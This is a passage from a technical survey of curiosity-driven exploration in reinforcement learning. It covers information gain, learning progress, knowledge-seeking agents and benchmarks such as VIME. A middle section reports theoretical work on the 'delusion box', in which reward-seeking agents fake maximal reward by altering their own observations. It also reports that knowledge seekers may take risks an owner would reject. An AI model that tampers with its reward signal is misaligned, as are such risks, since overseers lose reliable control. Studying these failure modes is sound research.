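The description-length reward approaches information gain as observations accumulate, but by then information gain is close to zero. The sum over the future approaches information gain as the remaining episode gets longer, so it can be accurate early on, when there is still much to learn.

### Why the method fails in general

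In most environments, the result of an action also depends on the current state. For example, where a robot ends up after stepping left depends on where it started. This creates a different problem for each reward.

The description-length reward requires a prediction from the earlier state using the later belief. An in-context learner generally can't make this prediction because it always predicts from the latest state in its input. In experimental design the state doesn't matter, so the agent can query the model for the probability of getting the same result if it repeated the action.

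The sum over the future can still be computed, but it also counts knowledge of the current state. Suppose a signal switches between 0 and 1 with a probability of 0.1 at each step, and the agent already knows this. It learns nothing about the rule from seeing the current value, but it can better predict the next one. Each observation therefore yields 0.21 bits, even late in a very long episode. If the signal switched with a probability of 1/2, like a pixel of static, successive values would be independent and the reward would be zero. An agent with this reward would ignore pure static but could keep watching noise that persists from one frame to the next.

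Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward computed from finitely many of the in-context learner's predicted probabilities can match information gain on average in every decision process.

A small example illustrates the idea of the proof. One agent knows that a signal switches with probability 0.25. Another thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.45. Both predict a switch with probability 0.25, so a reward based only on the next step has the same average for both. But the first agent has nothing to learn, while the second can expect 0.17 bits of information from the next step.

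A reward based on predictions of the next two steps could distinguish these agents, since the second gives a higher probability to two switches in a row. But for any fixed number of steps, other priors cause the same problem. The probability of a sequence of a given length depends only on a limited number of the prior's moments, which are the averages of the switching probability, its square, its cube and so on, and two different priors can have all of these moments in common. They can still differ in how much there is to learn, because the information gain also depends on the average entropy of a switch, which no finite set of moments determines.

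The theorem rules out a reward that is exact everywhere, but it doesn't establish how large the error must be, and a biased reward may still guide an agent well. Elmoznino and colleagues also describe a way to approach information gain in the limit. The agent leaves a gap of skipped steps after an observation and measures how much the observation improves predictions of everything after the gap. If the influence of the environment's earlier states gradually fades, the error approaches zero as both the gap and the remaining episode grow without bound. Sequence models handle long inputs well but predict poorly across long gaps in the observations.

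### Three tests of in-context curiosity

Elmoznino and colleagues tested the rewards in three experimental design environments. In each, they pretrained a transformer on randomly chosen actions, froze it, and used its predictions to reward a separate policy.

The first task was to learn an unknown function over a square by measuring it at chosen points. The square was divided into a checkerboard of 64 cells. Measurements in half the cells had almost no noise, while in the other half the noise had a variance of 5, compared with 1 for the function itself. Each episode used a new function but the same noise pattern. The test score measured how well the collected data predicted the function elsewhere. Policies trained on either progress reward scored as well as a policy trained directly on the test score. The policy trained on surprisal did worse than random choice, and its test score fell as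 training raised its reward.

In the code-breaking game Mastermind, the policy had eight guesses to identify a code of seven pegs in six colours, out of 279,936 possible codes. Without noise, surprisal worked about as well as the other rewards. In a noisy version, one colour never appeared in the code, and whenever the policy guessed it, the game replaced it with a random colour before giving feedback. The policy trained on surprisal then did worse than random guessing, while the two progress rewards continued to work.

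In the third task, Alchemy, the policy had five experiments to discover how six potions transform 108 types of stone. Without noise, surprisal and the sum over the future both did well, and the description-length reward did somewhat worse. When one type of stone turned into a random stone, surprisal again did worse than chance and the sum over the future did best.

These results support the theory only under conditions that favour the method. None of the environments had the dependence on earlier states that causes problems in the general case, and the transformers had trained on environments of the same kind as the test ones. The calculations also assume short episodes with a clear end. In one long life, the agent's history would exceed the input length, and the complete future would never be available to look back over.

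### Apparent progress from noise

An agent that measures progress from samples can record improvement where there is none. Suppose the error on a task is pure noise with standard deviation σ = 0.3. The agent averages its error over 25 trials, then over the next 25, and takes the absolute difference as its progress.

Each average has a standard deviation of 0.3 / √25, or 0.06. The difference between two independent averages has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 0.085. The average size of a bell-curve variable around zero is about 0.80 times its standard deviation, so the apparent progress is about 0.07. For n trials in each average, the formula is

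average apparent progress = 2σ / √(πn)

Now suppose the agent could instead work on a noise-free task where its error falls by 0.002 per trial. The two averages would differ by 0.05, so the agent would prefer the noise. With 100 trials in each average, the apparent progress on the noise falls to 0.034, and the measured progress on the real task rises to 0.2 if the agent keeps improving at the same rate. But longer averages respond more slowly. After learning stops, they continue to show progress for 200 trials, until both contain only trials from after that point.

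In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) used changes in success rate to choose training tasks for an agent in the video game Minecraft. Measuring these changes over too short an interval gives what they call "the slope of the noise", while too long an interval misses recent changes. They show that an intermediate interval gives the smallest expected squared error whenever the success rate follows a curve. Their own estimate is the difference between a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of all past results.

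The problem is worst when the agent compares single scores. *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (2023) describes a method that takes the absolute difference between the latest score and the score on the most similar earlier task. According to the paper, this difference can be high without any real learning. With n = 1, the pure-noise task above would show progress of 0.34.

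Keeping the sign of the difference removes this bias, because rises and falls average out to zero. But noise can still mislead an agent that looks for the largest recent improvement among many tasks. With ten independent noise tasks and averages of 25 trials, the largest signed difference is 0.13 on average. The apparent improvement tends to vanish in later trials, so a policy that learns from its average reward should eventually stop choosing these tasks.

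### Plateaus, setbacks and relearning

Even if error were measured perfectly, progress would still differ from learning. The next table shows the error on one task over time and the total for each of three possible rewards: the signed change in error, improvements only, and the absolute change.

| Course of the error | Signed | Improvements only | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau: 0.5 → 0.5 → 0.5 → 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
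| Temporary rise: 0.5 → 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Forgetting and relearning: 0.5 → 0.2 → 0.5 → 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

On a plateau, all three rewards are zero until the final drop. An agent that gives up early never receives the 0.3, and before the drop the task looks exactly like static. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) shows that a network may still be learning during this time. In transformers whose error stayed flat and then fell abruptly, the attention pattern, which determines how the network combines parts of its input, improved gradually before the drop. A reward based on error would have missed this improvement. A reward for changes in the network's weights might have detected it, but noise also changes the weights.

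Giving up may still be sensible on average. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the chance of another breakthrough in compression falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and they confirmed the trend in experiments with three simple types of computer program. Their result covers data of all kinds, much of which can't be compressed further, whereas the transformers were trained on tasks they could learn. An agent usually can't distinguish these cases. Schmidhuber's 1991 system occasionally acts at random, which gives it some chance of returning to a task it has abandoned.

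A learner that replaces a crude rule with a better one may do worse before it does better, and a reward for learning progress can penalize this temporary rise in error. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses a reward called γ-progress, the error of an older model minus that of the current one, which can be negative. If the error rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward is −0.1, and the agent may abandon the task before the larger improvement that would follow. Treating negative rewards as zero removes this penalty, but taking their absolute value rewards the agent for getting worse.

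An agent that forgets can earn the same reward twice. The table's signed total stays at 0.3 only because the agent loses 0.3 when its error rises again. In practice, the agent may never receive that negative reward. A neural network often forgets one task while it trains on another, and Schmidhuber's 1991 system measures progress only in the current situation. If the error in one room rises while the agent is in another, the system doesn't record the rise, and the agent earns the full 0.3 again when it returns and relearns. Testing each new model on the whole history would detect the forgetting immediately, but each test would need more computation as the history grows.

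Absolute progress makes more sense when a training program uses it to decide which task to practise next. *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the absolute difference between recent and earlier scores so that the agent practises a task more when its performance on it is getting worse. Kanitscheider and colleagues compared the two choices in Minecraft. When they selected tasks by improvement alone, the agent repeatedly forgot and rediscovered a large share of the items it could obtain. When they also counted declines, it retained them. They plot only one run of each version, since a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but they report little variation between runs. The result doesn't carry over to an agent rewarded for absolute progress, because that agent can earn reward both by getting worse at a task and by recovering.

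## Proofs about agents that seek information over a lifetime

An agent that always takes the action with the largest immediate information gain can miss most of what there is to learn, because the most informative experiment may lie several uninformative steps away. Suppose an agent stands beside a coin of unknown bias, and a floor plan three steps down a corridor shows which of 16 equally likely layouts the building has. Reading the plan yields ln 16, or 2.77 nats, but the steps towards it yield nothing, since the agent already knows what walking does. The first flip of the coin yields an expected 0.19 nats. Later flips yield less and less, but never zero, so an agent that compares only immediate gains flips the coin forever. An agent that looks three actions ahead also stays with the coin, but one that looks four ahead walks to the plan and gains 2.77 nats, compared with the 0.52 expected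 from the first four flips.

### Adding up expected gains

To look ahead, the agent has to add up gains along a path. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, proved that this works for gains the agent expects, although it fails for surprises that have already happened. Let P0 be the agent's beliefs now, P1 its beliefs after the next observation, and P2 its beliefs after the one that follows. For each hypothesis,

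log (P2 / P0) = log (P2 / P1) + log (P1 / P0)

When each term is averaged over the hypotheses with weights P2, the left side is the total shift in belief, and the first term on the right is the Bayesian surprise of the second observation. The last term would be the surprise of the first observation if its weights were P1 instead of P2. Averaged over the possible second observations, P2 equals P1, because an agent that could predict the direction of its next change in belief would already have made that change. In expectation, the two gains therefore add up to the total shift.

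In the lever and lamp example, the undecided agent expects to gain 0.31 bits from the first pull and 0.24 from the second, which add up to the 0.55 bits it expects from treating the two pulls as a single experiment. But in the run described earlier, where the lamp lit and then stayed dark, the two surprises add up to 1.67 bits, although the agent only moved from even odds to certainty, a divergence of 1 bit. The first pull had moved it towards the wrong hypothesis, and part of the second surprise came from reversing that move. Sun and colleagues simulated 1,000 draws from a distribution with three outcomes. The sum of the surprises rose steadily, while the divergence from the original prior went up and down and ended far below the sum.

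Because expected gains add up, an agent can plan for them by dynamic programming, working backwards from its last action:

value of an action = its information gain + expected value of the best action after it

This plan is optimal for an agent with a fixed lifespan, but finding it requires considering every sequence of actions and observations. With two actions and two possible observations, ten steps produce about a million sequences and twenty produce about a trillion. For an agent that lives forever, the total gain from flipping one coin grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of flips, so every plan that includes infinitely many flips has the same infinite value. Discounting later gains solves this problem for the coin, but not in a world where richer experiments keep becoming available quickly enough.

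Sun and colleagues therefore turn to worlds with finitely many states, which the agent observes directly. After every observation, the agent plans as though its current estimates of the transition probabilities and gains would stay fixed. This shortcut ignores the fact that the agent learns less from a second visit than from the first. If n is the count for the least-tried action, the resulting error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², while the gains shrink as 1/n, so the values it computes approach the exact ones. The proof assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, and it guarantees little about the early stage, when most of the learning happens.

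A small experiment with 60 states covers that stage. Two clusters of five states, with random transitions inside them, lay at either end of a 50-state corridor where each move had a predictable result. In a typical run of 4,000 steps, the planning agent learned fastest, particularly at the start. The greedy agent also travelled back and forth between the clusters, so short-sightedness did less harm here than in the coin and floor plan examples. An agent that moved at random had trouble crossing the corridor. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action from the rewards received, did worst. With realised information gain as its reward, this agent never left the first cluster, because after a few attempts at entering the corridor it had nothing more to learn from those moves, while moves within the cluster still produced information gain.

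Q-learning had worked better in an earlier test by Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*. They rewarded an agent for how much each observation changed its estimated transition probabilities. They measured this change in three ways: the sum of the absolute differences, the absolute difference in entropy, and a variant of the KL divergence. All three shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken an action, and all are zero for an action with a fixed result.

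The smaller world had ten states and ten actions. In the first nine states, nine of the actions left the agent where it was and the tenth moved it to the next state. In the last state, every action sent it to a random state, so nearly everything worth learning was there. Random exploration was ahead for the first 8,192 steps. By 16,384 steps the curious agents had the better model, and by 262,144 steps their total error was 0.35, compared with 1.07 for random exploration. In a version with 100 states and 100 actions, the curious agent needed 26 million steps to build an almost complete model, while random exploration needed 1.6 billion.

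In this test, no nearby source of small gains held the agent back, whereas the first cluster did in the later experiment. The test also reveals little about how the agent handles noise, because the most informative state was the most random one, and an agent seeking surprisal would have gone there too.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

A separate line of work ignores limits on computation and studies how an ideal information seeker would act in almost any world. It starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) replaced AIXI's external reward with a drive to explore. He proved that the resulting agent's behaviour converges to the optimum for a class of horizons (rules for how far ahead the agent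 looks).

The knowledge-seeking agent has two main versions. The entropy-seeking version seeks observations that it considers improbable. This is sensible in a deterministic world, where each hypothesis either predicts an observation with certainty or rules it out, so an improbable observation eliminates many hypotheses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the two versions differ only in random worlds.

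The other version, KL-KSA, maximises expected information gain. *AIXIjs* (2017) tested both versions in a grid world with a noise source next to the starting square. The source produced so many equally likely observations that each was less probable than anything the agent expected to find by exploring. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring to watch it, while KL-KSA ignored it.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, proved that KL-KSA does not count noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. The second result is stronger than a proof of accurate prediction along the agent's own path, because an agent could predict accurately by sitting still in a dark room.

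In the simplest case, the agent has a list of hypotheses whose prior has finite entropy, so it can expect to gain only a finite amount of information over its lifetime. For the 16 layouts, the total is 2.77 nats. If the agent kept neglecting an action about which its remaining hypotheses disagreed, that action would still offer a gain as the gains from all other actions ran out, so the agent would eventually choose it. This argument does not cover the coin, because its possible biases form a continuum and the total has no upper limit. The true environment must also be on the list, which is why these proofs use a list as broad as "every computable environment".

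Nobody can run such an agent, but Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that, for a finite horizon, an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on a nearly optimal policy for either version. However, the program cannot in general detect when the guesses have settled.

### The delusion box

An agent that can act on the world can usually act on its own sensors too. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent, which at first passes observations through unchanged. With each action, the agent also sends the box a short program that transforms the next observation before the agent receives it.

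An ordinary reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If honest behaviour would earn an average of 0.5, the agent does this by the time it is more than two-thirds confident that the box exists. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations has the box display the observations that satisfy the goal, if this is quicker than reaching the goal without the box. An agent that seeks correct predictions has the box display something easy to predict.

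A knowledge seeker has no such use for the box. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau said that, unlike rewards, "knowledge cannot be faked". The agent wrote the box's program, so it knows what the box will show, and seeing it rules out nothing about the world behind. If the agent has the box display a floor plan it invented, all 16 layouts remain as likely as before, whereas seeing the real plan would give it 2.77 nats of information.

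Ring and Orseau formally claim only that the agent "will not consistently use" the box, so it may still try the box out and learn how it works. Their claim is about a version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that they support most of their statements with arguments rather than proofs.

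*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states two further conditions. The agent must not already be able to predict the environment, or it would have nothing left to learn. The box must be unable to produce all observations at random with equal probability. The second condition is necessary because the 2011 agent seeks entropy, and such a box would act as a noisy television that the agent could switch on at will. KL-KSA should not need this condition, since it would learn nothing about the world from noise it generated itself.

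The argument also relies on unlimited computing power. An agent with a small network could program the box to show the digits of pi, then fail to predict them. If it treated its mistakes as evidence about the world, it could keep changing its beliefs for no good reason. The argument also doesn't cover a practical learner that could overwrite its stored curiosity bonus, because it assumes that the box changes only observations and that the agent judges a history with a fixed formula.

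Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. *Model-based Utility Functions* objects that this goal is very specialised, and looks for a remedy that would also work for agents designed for other purposes. The objection seems right. A knowledge seeker is immune to the delusion box because knowledge is its only goal, and an agent that also seeks a task reward has a reason to fake that reward.

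### Exploration that destroys the explorer

Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. The knowledge seeker then has to protect itself, because a damaged agent can no longer choose informative actions. This makes it more cautious, but it still explores because it gains nothing from survival alone. Storck and colleagues had already noted that it is always possible to design an environment where curiosity may harm the agent.

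Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, turned the remark into a theorem. It applies to agents that seek a task reward and explore enough to be asymptotically optimal. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best that any policy could get from the agent's current position. This standard is weak, because an agent at the bottom of a pit meets it if no policy could do better from there.

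The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep repeating every sequence of actions that it keeps having the opportunity to try. Suppose it tries one of these sequences n times and then never again. A second environment could behave identically, except that the next try would bring maximal reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it never makes that try in the second one either and remains permanently short of the optimum there. If one of these sequences destroys the agent with a probability of at least 1 in 100 on each try, the chance of surviving 1,000 tries is at most about 0.00004, and it goes to zero as the tries continue.

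The agent can escape destruction only if the dangerous opportunities stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call this outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can no longer find any way to destroy itself has lost much of its freedom to act. They assume that the real environment offers no way to earn near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could safely stop exploring.

Seeking information gain does not keep an agent safe. BayesExp explores whenever its expected information gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduces Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Both agents are asymptotically optimal, Inq in the stricter sense if its horizon is bounded. But according to Cohen and colleagues, both end up destroyed or incapacitated.

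The theorem does not apply directly to KL-KSA, which has no task reward. Orseau and colleagues proved that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, as one would expect, since a known trap offers no information and cuts off all later information. But the agent may risk a suspected trap. Suppose it thinks that a door has a 1% chance of locking behind it forever in an empty room. Finding out whether the door locks yields an expected 0.056 nats, while the expected loss is 1% of whatever the agent could still learn elsewhere. If that amount is 10 nats, the agent stays out, but once less than 5.6 nats remain, it goes through the door. An agent that seeks information over a lifetime thus postpones the gamble, which becomes more attractive as the safe experiments run out. Because it weighs only information, it may take a risk that an owner who wants it back would reject.

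Sun and colleagues avoid the problem in their convergence proof by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Cohen and colleagues object to this common assumption because it leaves real dangers out of the theory.

One alternative is to give up on asymptotic optimality, as AIXI does by exploring only while the expected reward justifies it. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent with a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky one that gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. At the start, trying the risky action has a value of at least 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the safe one, so the agent tries it. After a failure at step 100, the chance that the risky action will ever give a reward is 1 in 103, and the value of another try is at most 0.46. The agent therefore stops trying it and may never get the higher reward.

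Another option is to leave exploration to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues' agent Mentee never explores on its own. It hands control to a mentor, such as a human pilot, with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. The mentor decides how to explore, so safety depends entirely on the mentor's judgement. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and stops handing over control. This requires that the agent's horizon not keep growing and that the mentor's policy be among those the agent considers. In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes, Mentee did better than both its weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

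### Matching the reward to the environment

These proofs assume that the agent's goal is to learn about its environment, or at least that such learning leads to reward. Whether information gain is the right signal depends on what curiosity is for. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) distinguish why we are curious (the long-term objective) from what we are curious about (the reward that drives each action).

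Simulated agents explored many small, generated environments that differed in size, randomness and connections. Each agent counted transitions, planned ahead with its current estimates, and sought one of six intrinsic rewards. The familiar ones are novelty (visiting rarely seen states), surprisal and information gain. Empowerment favours states where the agent's actions have many different but predictable outcomes. The maximum occupancy principle rewards unlikely transitions together with varied actions. Successor-predecessor intrinsic exploration favours states that are hard to reach from most others.

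| Objective | Measure | Usually the best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Discover the environment | share of states never visited | information gain |
| Model it accurately | error in the transition probabilities | information gain |
| Keep visiting all of it | evenness of visits across states | novelty |

Information gain fades as the agent learns, which helps it cope with noise but makes it do less well on the third objective. An agent that has learned how a room works has no reason to return, even if something valuable might appear there later. A combination of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three objectives in every class of environment, and it also worked well for collecting task rewards. The ranking of the single rewards varied a lot with the environment, so calling one of them optimal means little without describing the environment and the objective. The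 environments were small and the agent could recognise their states perfectly, which makes counting visits much easier than it is with camera images.

*An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (Nedergaard and Morales, 2026) uses axioms to narrow the choice of intrinsic reward. The reward must depend on the agent's information about the environment and stay the same however the agent represents it. Together with a condition on how agent and environment interact, these axioms leave only strictly concave functions of 1 divided by the occupancy, which is the share of time the agent spends in a state. Also requiring a principled trade-off between exploring and collecting task reward narrows the candidates to a family with one adjustable parameter. Two established methods, bonuses based on visit counts and exploration that maximises the entropy of the states visited, correspond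 to particular values of that parameter.

Information gain about the environment's rules does not generally belong to this family. It can differ between two states that the agent has visited equally often, if one behaves predictably and the other does not. The axioms thus lead to something close to novelty. In the simulations by Gruaz and colleagues, novelty was the best reward for even coverage but usually not the best for building a model. Occupancy also brings back the problem with static. If every frame on the screen of 100 random pixels counts as a separate state, the agent will almost never see the same state twice, so nearly every frame earns the bonus for an unvisited state.

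## Exploration experiments in simulated control tasks and games

The simulated agents at the end of the previous section could recognise every state and count their visits to it. A robot's state, however, is a list of continuous numbers that almost never recurs exactly. Houthooft and colleagues give the example of Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker whose state and action together take 26 numbers. Splitting the range of each number into just ten intervals would require a table of visits with 10^26 entries. A neural network can generalise between similar states, but an exact Bayesian update of its weights is also infeasible. Researchers therefore approximate the change in belief and judge the results mainly by how soon the agent finds a reward or how much of its environment it visits.

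### VIME

VIME's world model is a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Instead of a single number for each weight, the network stores a bell curve. The mean is the agent's best estimate of the weight, and the width expresses its uncertainty. After each transition, the agent computes its reward in four steps:

1. It measures the slope for each weight, which is how steeply the log probability of the observed next state changes as the weight's bell curve shifts or widens.
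2. It takes one trial step towards new bell curves that make the observation more probable but stay close to the old ones. This is a second-order step, which divides each slope by the curvature of the KL divergence and so moves uncertain weights further than certain ones.
3. It computes the KL divergence between the new and old bell curves.
4. It divides the result by the average of the median divergences from a fixed number of recent trajectories.

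Because the trial step is small, a simple formula approximates the divergence in step 3. Leaving out a similar term for the widths, it is

Bayesian surprise ≈ ½ × (step size)² × sum over weights of (variance × slope²)

Houthooft and colleagues set the step size to 0.01. Suppose a model with one weight predicts that a cart's next position is the weight times the push, with an error variance of 1. The agent believes the weight is 1, with a variance of 0.5. It gives a push of 2 and expects the cart to reach position 2, but the cart ends up at 5, an error of 3. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the weight is the error times the push, or 6, so the surprise is ½ × 0.01² × 0.5 × 6², or 0.0009 nats. If more data had already reduced the weight's variance to 0.005, the same error would produce a hundredth of the surprise.

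In this example, VIME's reward is a squared prediction error weighted by the agent's uncertainty. Noise keeps producing errors, so the reward for observing it falls only as the bell curves representing that uncertainty narrow.

The agent uses the trial step only to compute the reward. It trains the world model later, on random samples from a store of recent transitions. The reward therefore measures how much the model would learn from each transition on its own, so ten identical transitions in the same round all receive the full reward.

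The division in step 4 keeps the reward on a steady scale, but it can also keep the reward from fading as the model learns, which is what makes Bayesian surprise attractive in theory. Suppose a typical transition gives 0.01 nats and an unusual one gives 0.02. After division by the median, the agent receives 1 and 2. If training later shrinks both surprises a hundredfold, the median shrinks too, and the agent still receives 1 and 2. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the reward stops mattering anyway, because the variance of the surprises goes to zero once the model is fully learned. That is true of the surprises before division, but the differences between the divided rewards disappear only if the surprises also become equal relative to one another.

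The main tests used three control tasks with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In MountainCar, a car has to get out of a valley; in CartPoleSwingup, a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright; and in HalfCheetah, a simulated runner has to move more than five units forward. Houthooft and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds and reported the median score. An agent that explored only by adding random noise to its actions almost never reached the goal in any task, and a bonus for squared prediction error did not do well either. With VIME, the agent reached the goal in most cases.

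VIME also made progress on SwimmerGather, where a two-link robot must learn to swim before it can collect apples and avoid bombs. On tasks with frequent rewards, it usually sped up learning, and it helped two weaker learning algorithms avoid settling on poor policies. It made no difference on CartPole, a balancing task where following the reward already leads to the best policy.

### Surprisal and learning progress on the same tasks

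Achiam and Sastry asked whether an agent could do as well without a belief over weights. Their world model is an ordinary network that outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the next state. They tried two bonuses. One was surprisal, and the other was learning progress over k updates of the model:

k-step learning progress = log probability under the current model − log probability under the model k updates earlier

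Both probabilities are for the transition the agent has just observed. The agent computes the bonus before the current model has trained on that transition, so the bonus reflects how much recent training has improved predictions of similar transitions. In a place unlike anything in the training data, both models may be equally wrong, and the agent may get little reward for reaching it.

The experiments covered VIME's three main tasks, plus SwimmerGather and a new swimming task called Swimmer, again with ten seeds. Without a bonus, the median score was zero on every task. Surprisal gave good results on all of them. Learning progress over one update worked only on CartPoleSwingup and HalfCheetah, and learning progress over ten updates did much worse.

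In MountainCar, the car's physics are so simple that the world model converged before the agent had found the goal. After that, the old and new models made the same predictions, so the bonus for learning progress dropped to exactly zero and the agent had no incentive to keep exploring.

Surprisal and one-update learning progress both solved HalfCheetah faster than VIME did in its published results. On CartPoleSwingup, both got stuck in poor policies more often than VIME and had lower median scores. On SwimmerGather, surprisal ended with about the same median score as VIME but varied more between runs, though Achiam and Sastry note that VIME's curve for that task represents only two seeds. Surprisal takes less computation because VIME needs a separate gradient for every transition.

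They also tested four Atari games, with agents that read the game's memory instead of the screen. In Pong, where ordinary exploration is enough, neither bonus made a difference. In BankHeist, agents rewarded for learning progress reached high scores almost 20% sooner than agents without a bonus, and agents rewarded for surprisal reached them 10% sooner. In Freeway, where the agent must cross a long road before it scores anything, six of ten runs without a bonus scored, compared with eight for learning progress and all ten for surprisal. Surprisal also worked best in Venture, the hardest of the four games.

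### What the benchmark results can show

Achiam and Sastry also tested whether solving the control tasks required a meaningful bonus. They calculated surprisal with a randomly initialised world model that they never trained, so the bonus depended on the agent's behaviour but not on what it had learned. With this bonus, the agent failed on most tasks but solved MountainCar.

VIME's success on MountainCar is therefore weak evidence for Bayesian surprise. Houthooft and colleagues ran their own control, adding random noise to the rewards, and it did not help. But fresh noise averages out over many attempts, whereas an untrained network always gives the same transition the same bonus, which the agent can learn to pursue. They also used MountainCar to illustrate that VIME leads the agent to visit a wider range of states.

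The main evidence from sparse rewards comes from CartPoleSwingup and HalfCheetah, along with two runs of SwimmerGather. The untrained bonus was not enough for these tasks, so the agent needed a signal that responded to its experience, but surprisal was enough. The control tasks are deterministic, so they can't show the advantage that information gain should have over surprisal when there is noise.

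VIME's lead over squared error also leaves open whether belief change is a better bonus than prediction error. Surprisal, which differs from squared error only in taking the model's predicted variance into account, beat squared error on the harder control tasks too, so the details of a prediction-error bonus can matter as much as the choice between error and belief change.

A bonus that helps an agent find the reward sooner in a sparse-reward benchmark doesn't necessarily track learning, because anything that sends the agent to more places may have the same effect. A direct test would compare the bonus for each transition with how much training on that transition improves results on separate data. In a small experiment in this direction, Houthooft and colleagues trained a network on a curve with one input, then introduced data from outside the range it had seen. The KL divergence rose sharply,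 then fell as the network learned the new data.

The learning-progress agent in MountainCar shows the opposite case. Its bonus measured learning as intended, and disappeared because the model had stopped improving. The agent still failed because it had learned the physics of the valley without reaching the reward. For a task like this, a bonus for visiting new places may be more useful than a bonus for learning.

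### Disagreement between models

An agent can estimate information gain by training several world models instead of maintaining a belief over weights. Each model starts from different random weights and usually trains on a different random sample of the agent's data. The models make similar predictions where there is plenty of data, but differ elsewhere because the data have not yet ruled out any of them.

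Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, show why this ensemble disagreement approximates information gain. If the models are equally probable hypotheses about the world, the information gain of an action is

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

This is the earlier rule that expected surprisal equals information gain plus aleatoric entropy, solved for the information gain. With one model for each hypothesis about the lever and lamp, it gives 0.31 bits for the first pull, as before. If both models predict a fair coin toss, the two entropies are equal and the gain is zero.

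*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) uses a simpler measure. Five networks each predict a single next state in compressed form, and the reward is the variance among their predictions. If the world's randomness has the same variance σ² everywhere, this reward ranks actions in roughly the same order as information gain. If we treat the predictions as normally distributed with variance τ², the information gain is given by the earlier formula for a noisy measurement, ½ ln (1 + τ² / σ²), which rises with τ².

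Disagreement and information gain can rank actions differently when some outcomes are noisier than others. Suppose the models' predictions have a variance of 1 for an action whose noise has a variance of 1, and a variance of 2 for another action whose noise has a variance of 16. Disagreement favours the second action, but the formula gives an information gain of 0.35 nats for the first and 0.06 for the second, so the agent would learn more from the first.

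The models must differ in their predictions, not just in the size of their errors. If one model predicts 1, another predicts −1 and the true value is 0, their errors are the same size even though they disagree. Pathak and colleagues found that rewarding the variance of the errors worked significantly worse than rewarding the variance of the predictions.

The agents played standard Atari games without receiving any reward from the game, and the researchers used the score only to assess exploration. Rewarding disagreement worked as well as or slightly better than rewarding prediction error in most games. One would expect this in games with little randomness, where both rewards send the agent to unfamiliar situations.

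Another advantage of disagreement over prediction error is that the agent can calculate it before acting, since it does not depend on what happens next. The agent can adjust its policy directly by following the gradient of the disagreement, instead of learning from rewards by trial and error. Pathak and colleagues used this on a real robot arm with objects on a table. After 700 interactions, the arm touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. But the prediction-error policy learned by trial and error, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training method.

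An ensemble is a small sample of the possible hypotheses. Models with the same design can all make the same mistake, and the agent then gets no reward for correcting it. The number of models also matters. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) proposes a different curiosity reward and reports that Shyam and colleagues' method outperforms it when the ensemble has 16 or more models.

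### Planning to disagree

An agent rewarded for surprise normally has to find something new by chance before it can learn to return to it, and by then it may no longer be new. Shyam and colleagues call the resulting waste "over-commitment". Their agent, MAX, instead uses its world models to search for actions for which the models predict different outcomes, then carries out the plan.

The first test of MAX used a chain of 50 states. The agent started near the left end and had 59 steps per episode. In about half of the states, the actions for left and right had swapped effects, so the agent had to learn each state separately. MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes. Two established methods, one that rewards novelty and one that uses several value estimates, had tried only 40% of them after 60 episodes. Unlike MAX, which only explored, these methods also pursued the task reward.

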